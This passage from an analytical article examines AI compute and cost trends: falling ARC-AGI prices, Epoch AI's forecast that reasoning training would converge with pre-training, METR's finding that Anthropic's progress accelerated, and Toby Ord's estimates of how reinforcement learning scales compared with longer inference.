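| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 98% | $0.52 | 5,800-fold | 58,000-fold |

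The price fell about 8,800-fold to $0.52 if it started at ARC Prize's latest estimate of $4,560. At Ord's rate of a fourfold fall per year, the price would have fallen about fivefold over these fourteen months, from $3,000 to about $600, for example. A 5,800-fold fall would have taken more than six years at that rate, and a 58,000-fold fall about eight.

Ord's "less than six years" was correct, but his central estimate was about four times too long, and ARC Prize's less precise prediction of a short timeline was more accurate. This holds for every cost estimate of the o3 run, because Claude Opus 4.6 was already cheaper than a person in February 2026.

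### Why a constant rate failed

Vahdati and colleagues attribute the roughly 390-fold drop in cost from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro largely to fewer parallel attempts per puzzle, rather than to fundamentally more efficient reasoning. The o3 run was unusually wasteful, so its cost was an inflated starting point for a forecast. The small run, which made only six attempts per puzzle, is a fairer test. It cost $20 or $26 per puzzle, depending on the estimate, and in November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro matched its score of about 75 percent for $0.49. That is a 40- to 50-fold fall in eleven months, whereas Ord's rate implies a 3.5-fold fall, so the waste explains only part of the forecast's error.

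Suppose a new model scores *d* points higher than the old one at every level of compute, and scores rise by *b* points per tenfold increase in compute. The new model then reaches any given score with 10^(*d*/*b*) times less compute. On a steep curve with *b* = 30, a 12-point improvement cuts the compute needed about 2.5-fold. On the flat stretch of the o3 run, where *b* was about 5.3, the same improvement cuts it more than 170-fold. A better model therefore saves the most compute where adding compute raises scores the least.

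This also makes sense for individual puzzles. If the preview found the right answer to a puzzle once in 500 attempts, it needed hundreds of attempts to have a good chance of solving it. A later model that gets it right half the time needs only one or two. Ord's annual factor is an average over AI improvements generally and doesn't depend on where on the curve the forecast begins. His five-year estimate allowed for only one of the three kinds of improvement he had described, a constant reduction in cost.

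### Benchmark training and a different o3

The fall in price on ARC-AGI-1 may exaggerate the fall in the price of reasoning. Chollet and colleagues believe that models now overfit the first two versions of the test, meaning that they have trained on so much similar material that their scores overstate how well they handle new problems. When the researchers tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning used the benchmark's own colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, even though the prompt contained only grids of numbers and mentioned neither colours nor ARC. They could not tell whether this was deliberate or measure how much it helped.

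OpenAI never sold the preview version of o3 that set the record. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 released that April was a different model, which OpenAI had tuned for chat and other products and did not offer at the preview's level of compute. OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC puzzles. That model scored 41 percent at low effort and 53 percent at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82 percent of those right, but ARC Prize warned against using that figure because the puzzles it answered tended to be the easier ones.

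The drop from 76 percent to 53 doesn't isolate the effect of the benchmark training, because the model, the compute and the product tuning also changed. It does show that a laboratory's best demonstrated score can be well above that of any product on sale. In April 2025 the system that scored 88 percent was not for sale, so availability was a practical limit as well as cost.

For forecasts of when gains will level off, the o3 run is mainly evidence against treating a cost limit as fixed. The run showed a real cost limit in December 2024, since no sensible buyer would pay $3,000 for a $3 puzzle. It gives no sign of a plateau in AI performance on these puzzles, because newer models have beaten the o3 preview's score with far less compute. Ten of the entries in ARC Prize's *Results* for June to November 2026 score exactly 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1. That looks like the ceiling of the test, which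 can no longer be used to rank the best models.

### What records on ARC-AGI-2 cost in 2026

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 with the same format but harder puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues put the average number of steps in a puzzle's rule at 2.7, up from 1.3 in ARC-AGI-1. The released version of o3 scored under 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2. By the end of the year, the best results came from spending heavily on each puzzle. Poetiq's program, which had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its answers, raised the model's score from 31 percent at $0.81 per puzzle to 54 percent at $31. This inference-time scaling on a fixed model gained about 14 points per tenfold increase in cost.

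*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that a system combining several companies' models then reached 72.9 percent at $38.99 per puzzle. The same system cost $19.69 per puzzle in its developer's run on the public puzzles. In that run, 84 percent of the calls to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors, and the paper suggests that retried calls inflated the higher figure. Reported costs therefore depend partly on how reliable a company's servers were during the run.

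The record price again did not last. In February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1 percent at $0.96 per puzzle, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a better result for a fortieth of the cost. The most accurate system that month was Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 84.6 percent at $13.62 per puzzle. It cost 14 times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro for 7.5 more points, so the highest scores were still expensive even though the cost of a given score had fallen. By 17 November 2026 the best score in ARC Prize's table was 95.8 percent, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, though the table doesn't list costs.

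### ARC-AGI-3 and a bill that shrinks with more reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it in as few actions as possible. ARC Prize reports the cost of the whole evaluation, which covers 55 unpublished games according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

A copy of the launch leaderboard on the forum Elektrine shows that leading models scored well under 1 percent at a cost of $2,200 to $8,900. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5 percent for over $10,000. In July GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts the cost at close to $20,000. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent later that month, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

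ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported in September that Astra scored 62.7 percent for about $26,000 with a standard set-up, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9 percent for about $19,000 when ARC Prize let it use OpenAI's own method of carrying its reasoning from one step to the next. This cost less partly because Astra did not have to work things out again.

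More reasoning also lowered the total cost. In the standard set-up, Astra scored 17.5 percent at low effort for $38,166 and 62.7 percent at maximum effort for $26,098. This is probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves, and every move uses tokens. The log-linear picture assumes that more reasoning per step means more tokens overall, which may not hold in tasks with many steps.

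Astra's record run still cost much more than human players. If the evaluation had 55 games, the run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed, so Astra cost roughly 20 times as much as a person who finished. That gap is far smaller than the thousandfold one Ord had set out to forecast. GPT-6.2 reached 100 percent on 17 November 2026, but ARC Prize's table does not list the cost of that run either.

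## Whether reasoning training is running out of room to grow

Much of the fall in ARC-AGI prices came from newer models, which needed fewer attempts to find an answer. Forecasts of inference scaling therefore depend on how fast developers can keep improving models, and reasoning training has been one of their main methods since 2024. According to a 2025 essay from Epoch AI, better prompts helped the original GPT-4, but the returns diminished sharply as its chains of thought grew. Longer reasoning began to improve results reliably once developers trained models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

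If developers can't keep scaling up reasoning training, later models may not learn to make good use of ever larger token budgets. This would be an input slowdown.

### Epoch AI's forecast of May 2025

Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, argued in May 2025 that reasoning training had room to grow, but probably not by many orders of magnitude. OpenAI had trained o3 with ten times the reasoning-training compute of o1 and released it four months after o1. DeepSeek had used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for reinforcement learning on R1, which scored close to o1. The largest training runs of any kind exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

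If reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would soon use as much compute as the largest training runs. After that, a developer could scale it up only by enlarging its largest run, and total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI thought reasoning training might catch up within a year, and that progress in reasoning models might then slow.

### Working out the date

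The largest runs also grow while reasoning training catches up with them. The time to convergence, in years, is therefore

*T* = *G* / (*r* − *f*)

where *G* is the gap between the two in orders of magnitude, *r* is the yearly growth of reasoning-training compute and *f* is the yearly growth of the largest runs, also in orders of magnitude. Fourfold growth gives *f* = log₁₀ 4 = 0.60. The gap between 6 × 10²³ and 10²⁶ is 2.2 orders of magnitude. Tenfold growth every four months makes *r* equal to 3, so *T* = 2.2 / 2.4 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months from May 2025.

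The table also covers the case where o1 used about as much reasoning compute as R1. Then o3 would have used ten times as much, and the gap would have been only 1.2 orders of magnitude.

| Tenfold growth every | Orders of magnitude per year | Convergence if the best models were at R1's level | Convergence if they were at ten times R1's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.0 | January 2026 | September 2025 |
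| 4 months | 3.0 | April 2026 | November 2025 |
| 5 months | 2.4 | August 2026 | January 2026 |

At the middle growth rate, a tenfold error in the estimated starting point moves the convergence date by only five months. The growth rate is the weaker part of the forecast, because it comes from a single interval between two releases. OpenAI first announced o1 in September 2024 and released o3 seven months later. Tenfold growth every seven months is 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, which would delay convergence from R1's level until May 2027.

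### How much a slowdown in compute would slow the models

Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year, or 3 orders of magnitude. If growth slowed to fourfold a year, it would add 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and the next tenfold increase would take 20 months instead of four.

Performance would slow by the same factor only if two further assumptions hold, one of which is that returns to reasoning training are log-linear. Evidence for this was thin in 2025. OpenAI had published a curve for o1 that looked log-linear, and DeepSeek's accuracy had risen roughly log-linearly with training steps, but both results concerned mathematics or coding. Epoch AI knew of no rigorous study.

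The other assumption is that compute produced the gains. Suppose compute accounts for a share *c* of yearly progress, and better data and algorithms supply the rest at an unchanged rate. Progress after convergence would run at 1 − 0.8*c* times its earlier speed. That is a fifth of the earlier speed if compute accounted for all the progress, 60 percent if it accounted for half, and 84 percent if it accounted for a fifth. Epoch AI acknowledged that innovations in data or algorithms might have caused most of the progress in reasoning models, in which case the slowdown could be mild.

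### How Epoch AI estimated o1's compute

The claim that o3 used ten times o1's compute comes from a chart of AIME scores against compute in OpenAI's o3 livestream. The presenters did not say which kind of compute they meant. Epoch AI inferred that it was reasoning-training compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart used about 10,000 times less than o3 and still scored around 25 percent. A model trained with that little compute in total would probably be hopeless at competition mathematics.

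The chart gave no absolute amounts, so Epoch AI used R1 as a stand-in for o1. It estimated that R1's reasoning training generated about 2 trillion tokens and cost roughly $1 million, or a fifth of what DeepSeek spent on pre-training the underlying model. But o1 cost much more to run than R1 and was probably larger, which would have made each training token more expensive. DeepSeek may also have trained more efficiently, since it had fewer chips.

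Benchmark scores can be a poor guide to how much compute went into a model's reasoning training. Nvidia used around 10²³ operations on reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, less than 1 percent of its base model's pre-training compute, and the model matched DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks. Microsoft used under 10²⁰ for Phi-4-reasoning. Both companies had first trained their models on worked solutions written by other reasoning models, so they could benefit from compute that DeepSeek or OpenAI had already used. Frontier developers have no stronger model whose solutions they could train on.

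Epoch AI drew on an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei implied that spending on reasoning training was still far below hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch concluded that the reasoning training for o1, and probably o3, was smaller than the largest training runs, though perhaps not by much.

### Finding enough problems

Epoch AI warned that developers might not find, write or generate enough varied problems for reasoning training. More chips wouldn't solve this. A model that already solves most of the available problems learns little from further training on them.

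The shortage should be worse in some fields than in others. According to the Epoch AI essay on the effects of reasoning models, a proof assistant can verify any number of mathematical proofs automatically. A robot arm may need several minutes for each attempt to load a dishwasher, so it produces very little feedback. Video editing is slow to learn because someone with taste has to judge the result. The essay therefore predicted fast progress in mathematics and slower progress at using a computer reliably.

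Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found some support for this pattern. Three of the four measures of progress it examined sped up when reasoning models arrived. These were the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines results from many tests), METR's time horizons, and an index of mathematics tests. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, a coding test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The report suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at conditions like these. It also cautions that WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

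The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, so they give little evidence of how far reasoning training can go in fields where answers are hard to check. A shortage of training problems could already be slowing progress in those fields without affecting the main indices.

### Research compute and final training runs

Developers also spend compute on finding out what to train. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of released models' training runs with total research spending at three companies. The rest of that spending went on experiments, generating training data, and models the companies never released.

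| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's operation count, the price of renting chips and the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Their estimates have wide error bars. MiniMax's share would fall to about 12 percent without its Hailuo video models, though this is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

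These shares affect the convergence forecast in opposite directions, depending on whether experiments must grow with final runs. A developer might use 100 units of research compute, 10 of them on final runs. If the experiments already done are enough, it can make its final runs ten times larger with a total of 190 units. If experiments have to grow in proportion, the same increase needs 1,000 units. Epoch AI noted in its 2025 forecast that a persistent research overhead would stop reasoning models from scaling as far as expected.

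Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, because much of the work consists of generating attempts. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training achieves 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed. For reinforcement learning, they give 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. At the midpoints, an operation costs at least twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pre-training, whichever of the two ranges is used. A developer's spending on the two stages would therefore become equal before their operation counts did, and money would start to limit growth a little earlier than the table of dates suggests.

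Total spending might also grow faster than Epoch AI assumed. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026. If that revenue paid for eightfold annual growth in training compute, the compute used for reasoning training would grow by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year after convergence, and the slowdown would be about threefold instead of fivefold.

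### Grok 4 and the end of the cheap phase

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provided an early test in July 2025. At the launch of its Grok 4 model, it presented a chart on which reinforcement learning used as much compute as pre-training, after a roughly tenfold increase over the previous model. On xAI's account, then, the two stages had reached the same scale at one company only two months after Epoch AI published its forecast. That is earlier than any date in the table, which suggests that reasoning training had already grown well past R1's level by May.

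The absolute size of Grok 4's training is less certain. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a late 2025 article in the AI publication Transformer, reports a dubious claim that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ operations, along with other estimates closer to 10²⁶. It also says that nobody judged Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, although xAI had pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". If he is right, large amounts of compute could not make up for weaker algorithms in Grok 4, which counts against the assumption that compute produced most of the gains.

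By that time the cost of post-training, which includes reasoning training, was becoming comparable to that of pre-training across the industry. Transformer quotes Epoch AI's researchers as saying that the growth rates of the time probably couldn't last "much more than a year". It also reports that Josh You expected no developer to carry out a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ operations until 2027. Fourfold yearly growth from 10²⁶ operations in May 2025 would reach 10²⁷ at about the same time, in January 2027.

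Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The publication Transformer attributes this partly to a shortage of chips and partly to the better return on reasoning training, which for a time gave similar gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, described pre-training as waiting for reasoning to "catch up to log-linear returns". In his view, convergence ends a period of unusually cheap progress, and developers then return to scaling pre-training and reasoning training together.

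### The Epoch Capabilities Index since convergence

If compute had driven nearly all the gains, models should have improved much more slowly after convergence. Epoch AI's index is the longest public record for checking this. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score rose from about 142 (o1, December 2024) to 150 (GPT-5, August 2025), or about 12 points a year, and then to 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026), or about 16 points a year.

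If progress had continued at 14 points a year until April 2026, the middle date in the table, and then slowed to a fifth of that rate, the best score in September 2026 would have been about 160. If the slowdown had begun with Grok 4 in July 2025, it would have been about 153. The actual score of 167 rules out a fivefold slowdown on either date, at least for the abilities the index measures.

The record is still compatible with a milder or later slowdown. A model released in September finished training earlier, so a change of pace in the spring might only begin to appear in models released in the autumn. Developers may also have made up for slower compute growth with better algorithms and data, or with more inference compute per question. Such causes are hard to separate. According to Epoch AI's April report, developers scaled up inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and introduced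 models that write reasoning tokens over the same few months, around the time progress sped up.

That April report found that reasoning models were improving two to three times faster than earlier models, but its method was poorly suited to finding a later slowdown. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the data and tested how well each predicted results up to a year ahead. Five of the curves could only bend upward. The most accurate of the eight fitted a single straight line to all reasoning models. Only one curve had a movable break, and it allowed just one break, which would probably fall at the 2024 speed-up. If reasoning models had begun to slow in early 2026, none of these curves would likely have shown it.

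### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR, which measures AI time horizons, had access to better data. It worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The data covered pre-training, reinforcement learning, training compute in each area and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR also interviewed about 15 staff members.

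Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces the finding that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

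The period covers most of the dates on which reasoning training should have converged with total training compute. METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so progress at Anthropic sped up without a matching change in the input that Epoch AI's forecast relied on. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this assessment and said its understanding of these bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

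The public index can look steady while Anthropic's accelerates because the two cover different models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Adding recent models raised the estimated acceleration above the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate.

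Infobae reports that METR itself gave two reasons to be careful with the result. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Reasoning training also works best on easily verified tasks, so the investigation doesn't settle whether the method is running short of problems for other kinds of tasks.

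Outsiders can't check the evidence either. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The full figures on reasoning-training compute, which would test Epoch AI's forecast directly, are among the kinds of data missing from the public version. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

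#### Whether the limit moves to research compute

METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that about 80 percent of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and thought that other causes had played a large role in late 2025. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

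Karthik Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, since an idea is worth little until someone tests it. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

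where labour includes work done by AI. If both inputs double, progress doubles, but on a logarithmic scale labour accounts for only 55 percent of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent would leave AI with 44 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli's own conclusion is that AI's share is under half.

The dispute affects what would cause a slowdown in inputs. In Tadepalli's model, if AI systems did ten times as much research work with no extra compute, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast, since 10^0.55 is about 3.5. Each further tenfold increase in labour would multiply the speed by 3.5 again only if the formula held at such extremes, and researchers without enough compute for their experiments would presumably reach a limit sooner. Anthropic's pace could then depend mostly on how quickly it adds chips for experiments, even if its final training runs still had room to grow.

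## Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning scales half as well as longer thinking

How much a slowdown in reasoning training matters depends on how much each further tenfold increase would have improved models. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025, revised as a preprint a month later) estimated that ten times more reasoning training improves a model about as much as letting it write three times as many tokens. If he is right, once growth in reasoning training slows, cost would limit further gains, because developers would have to pay for them on every task.

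### Two charts from the launch of o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1, has two charts of the share of AIME questions that o1 answered correctly in a single attempt. The left chart plots it against reinforcement-learning compute and the right chart against inference compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI left the numbers off them.

Ord worked out that each axis covers almost exactly two orders of magnitude, and a version of the charts that OpenAI released in 2025, with relative numbers on the axes, confirmed this. Over that range, reasoning training raised the score from about 33 to 66 percent, while inference raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. That is a gain of 16.5 points per tenfold increase for training and 30 for inference. Ord describes the training slope as almost exactly half the inference slope.

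At half the slope, the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude. Inference needs two to go from 20 to 80 percent, so training needs four, or 10,000 times more compute. The relationship can be written as

*s* = *a* + 30 log₁₀ *I* + 15 log₁₀ *R*

where *s* is the score, *I* is inference compute per task and *R* is reasoning-training compute. Multiplying *R* by some factor then has the same effect as multiplying *I* by its square root. Ten times more training is worth 3.2 times more inference, and 10,000 times more training is worth 100 times more inference.

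Ord rounded these numbers. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, a 60-point gain takes 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4,300 times more compute. But the data points for reinforcement learning all lie in the steepest, middle part of the S-curve, so going from 20 to 80 percent would probably take more. The comparison also comes from a few data points on one exam.

Ord linked the shallow training slope to how little a model learns from each attempt. He estimated that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training does. But a reader pointed out that a constant difference of this kind would shift the curve sideways without changing its slope, and Ord agreed.

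Growing answer length is a better candidate explanation, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer answers as its training went on. If the average attempt lengthens in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. A score that rises linearly with the logarithm of steps would then rise half as steeply with the logarithm of compute. Developers could reduce this effect by limiting the length of attempts, so the shallow slope may not be permanent.

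### Checks against o3 and GPT-5

Ord tested the estimate on later OpenAI models in three ways, each of which needs an assumption that outsiders can't confirm.

The chart from OpenAI's o3 livestream follows o1's training over three orders of magnitude and o3's over one more, using a different version of AIME. The score rises from about 26 to 88 percent, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the slope in the o1 chart. This check assumes, as Epoch AI did, that the axis measures reasoning-training compute, and that OpenAI changed little else between the two models. But Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI think o3 may well have started from GPT-4.1, a newer base model than GPT-4o, which they think o1 was built on.

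The second check uses token counts. If o3 had ten times o1's reasoning training, Ord's estimate implies that it should reach the same scores with about a third of the tokens, and OpenAI's chart shows a gap of about that size. But Ord attributes the whole gap to the extra training. If a better base model or better data accounts for part of it, the extra training cut token use by less than a factor of three, and Ord's estimate would overstate how well reinforcement learning scales.

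GPT-5 also matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on the software test SWE-bench and the science test GPQA Diamond. Ord would expect this if GPT-5 had ten times as much reasoning training as o3, but OpenAI has not published that figure, and he has no separate estimate of it. Reasoning training would have scaled as well as inference if GPT-5 had only three times as much, and a quarter as well if it had 100 times as much. Without the figure, the result is compatible with his rule but can't be used to test it.

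Ord had no training curves from other companies. He argued that their models perform about as well as OpenAI's, so none of those companies can be scaling reinforcement learning much better. That follows only if the companies all use similar amounts of compute for it.

### From 10,000 to 1,000,000

Ord's larger estimate is that reasoning training needs 1,000,000 times more compute to match the gain from one step in the GPT series. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last, which Ord takes to be worth about 1,000 times more inference. He estimates that reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so three orders become six.

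The estimate of how much inference compute can replace pre-training compute comes partly from board games. Andy Jones found in 2021 that programs playing Hex could make up for less training by searching further ahead. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) replicated and extended his results in *Trading off compute in training and inference*. For weak programs, it took a bit more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of extra search to replace one order of magnitude of training, while for strong programs 1.1 orders of magnitude of search replaced 1.6 of training. Near perfect play, search and training could no longer substitute for each other.

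For language models, Villalobos and Atkinson expected the rate to depend on the task:

- On most language tasks, 1 to 2 orders of magnitude of inference would save about 1 order of training.
- On tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning, 2 to 3 orders would save about 2.
- On tasks where a program can check answers cheaply, 5 to 6 orders would save 3 to 4.

Ord's thousandfold figure is the upper end of the range for reasoning tasks. He had earlier made a looser estimate from the same two studies in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, where one order of magnitude of inference was equivalent to between half an order and a full order of magnitude of pre-training. Ruiloba Portilla later put the rate at 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training. The table uses Ord's factor of two to convert each rate into one for reinforcement learning.

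| Exchange rate | Inference equal to 100 times more pre-training | Reasoning training equal to 100 times more pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's earlier range, favourable end | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla | 630 times | 400,000 times |
| Ord, October 2025 | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Ord's earlier range, unfavourable end | 10,000 times | 100,000,000 times |

The million-fold figure is therefore the middle of a range that covers four orders of magnitude, and any doubt about the factor of two would widen it. Villalobos and Atkinson also wrote before reasoning models existed, and they expected most techniques to allow only limited substitution.

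They also measured something different from what Ord needs. In their example of AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, a smaller model matched one with ten times its training compute by using 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference than the larger model. That was 3 orders of magnitude more than the smaller model would have used on its own. Ord is asking how much a given model must increase its own inference, so the relevant number is 3, which would make his estimate higher.

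Ord illustrated the scale with Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs. A million times more compute would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres of 200,000 GPUs, and using five years of the world's electricity for the training run. He concluded that more reasoning training could not deliver another GPT-sized step in the foreseeable future.

Inference would not easily supply the same step to ordinary users either, because of its cost. Ord has said in discussion that many people pay about a dollar a day for AI. A thousandfold increase in tokens would raise that to about $1,000 a day at constant prices, and he thinks most people would stop at about $10.

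### What the next tenfold increase costs

Developers scaled up reasoning training despite these poor returns because it initially used so little compute. If *ρ* is reasoning-training compute as a fraction of pre-training compute, a tenfold increase in reasoning training multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10*ρ*) / (1 + *ρ*).

| Reasoning training as a share of pre-training | Total training compute after a tenfold increase |
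|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 3.75% | 1.33 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

The first row is Ord's illustration of the move from o1 to o3, with total training rising from 1.01 to 1.1 times pre-training. The second uses a figure for R1-Zero from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments Epoch AI later cited in arguing against Ord. The 100 percent row is the level that xAI's chart suggested Grok 4 had reached.

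When reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, a developer can get the equivalent of three times as many tokens per task by increasing total training compute by 9 percent. Ord calls this a great deal for a company with many users, since tripling the tokens would triple what it pays to serve them. When reinforcement learning already uses as much compute as pre-training, the same improvement requires 5.5 times as much total training compute.

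Even an expensive increase in reasoning training can be cheaper than using more tokens. Suppose a developer spends *P* on pre-training a model, *ρP* on reasoning training, and *D* on running it for customers over its lifetime. Ten times more reasoning training costs an extra 9*ρP*, once. Getting the same gain from 3.2 times as many tokens costs an extra 2.2*D*. When reasoning training costs as much as pre-training (*ρ* = 1), increasing it tenfold is cheaper if *D* is more than about 4.2 times *P*. The next tenfold increase is cheaper only if *D* is more than about 42 times *P*.

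Ord notes that the leading companies already spend more on deployment than on training. A developer with enough chips could therefore justify one increase beyond the point of equality for a very popular model, but probably not two. This calculation supports Ord's claim that the cheap phase is ending, but it doesn't show that developers should stop scaling there.

### One or two more jumps, then slower progress from 2027

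In October 2025, Ord thought that reasoning training at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not quite match pre-training yet, but was probably close. He expected that another tenfold increase in reasoning training might bring one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, and that cheap scaling would then end. In the November preprint, he allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more reasoning training. By his own estimate, those increases would help about as much as using 3 or 10 times more tokens per task, respectively.

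Ord told a reader in 2026 that he expected "a bit of slowdown" that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought compute for reasoning training could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and that developers could then manage another tenfold increase because OpenAI had already used about ten times more compute to pre-train GPT-4.5.

Ord attached several caveats to this forecast of a slowdown in inputs. New chips and better algorithms could make the timing less clear. Time horizons might keep rising through heavier spending on inference, because METR's tests take little account of cost. He has also said that his main claim is that growth in compute will help less than it used to, not that AI progress as a whole will slow. Other factors, such as AI systems doing AI research, could speed progress up.

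The small slowdown Ord expected for 2026 had not appeared in Epoch AI's capabilities index by September. It is too early to judge his 2027 forecast. METR found that growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. This fits the narrower claim, since it suggests a source of progress that Ord's arithmetic leaves out.

### Whether early gains came from training or from longer answers

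Ord expects inference to account for most future gains partly because he thinks it has accounted for most of the gains so far. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model. He drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different token counts. He credits reinforcement learning with the gain at equal length, which is the vertical distance from the base model's score to the line. The rest of the improvement comes from moving along the line to answers up to 30 times as long.

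| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ho and Berg had reached a different split from the same pair of models. From how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, they estimated that the older model would have needed about ten times as much pre-training to match the newer one, with a range from 1 to 100 times. Without extended reasoning, Sonnet 3.7 got about half of that gain on a logarithmic scale, so Epoch AI credited training and longer reasoning about equally.

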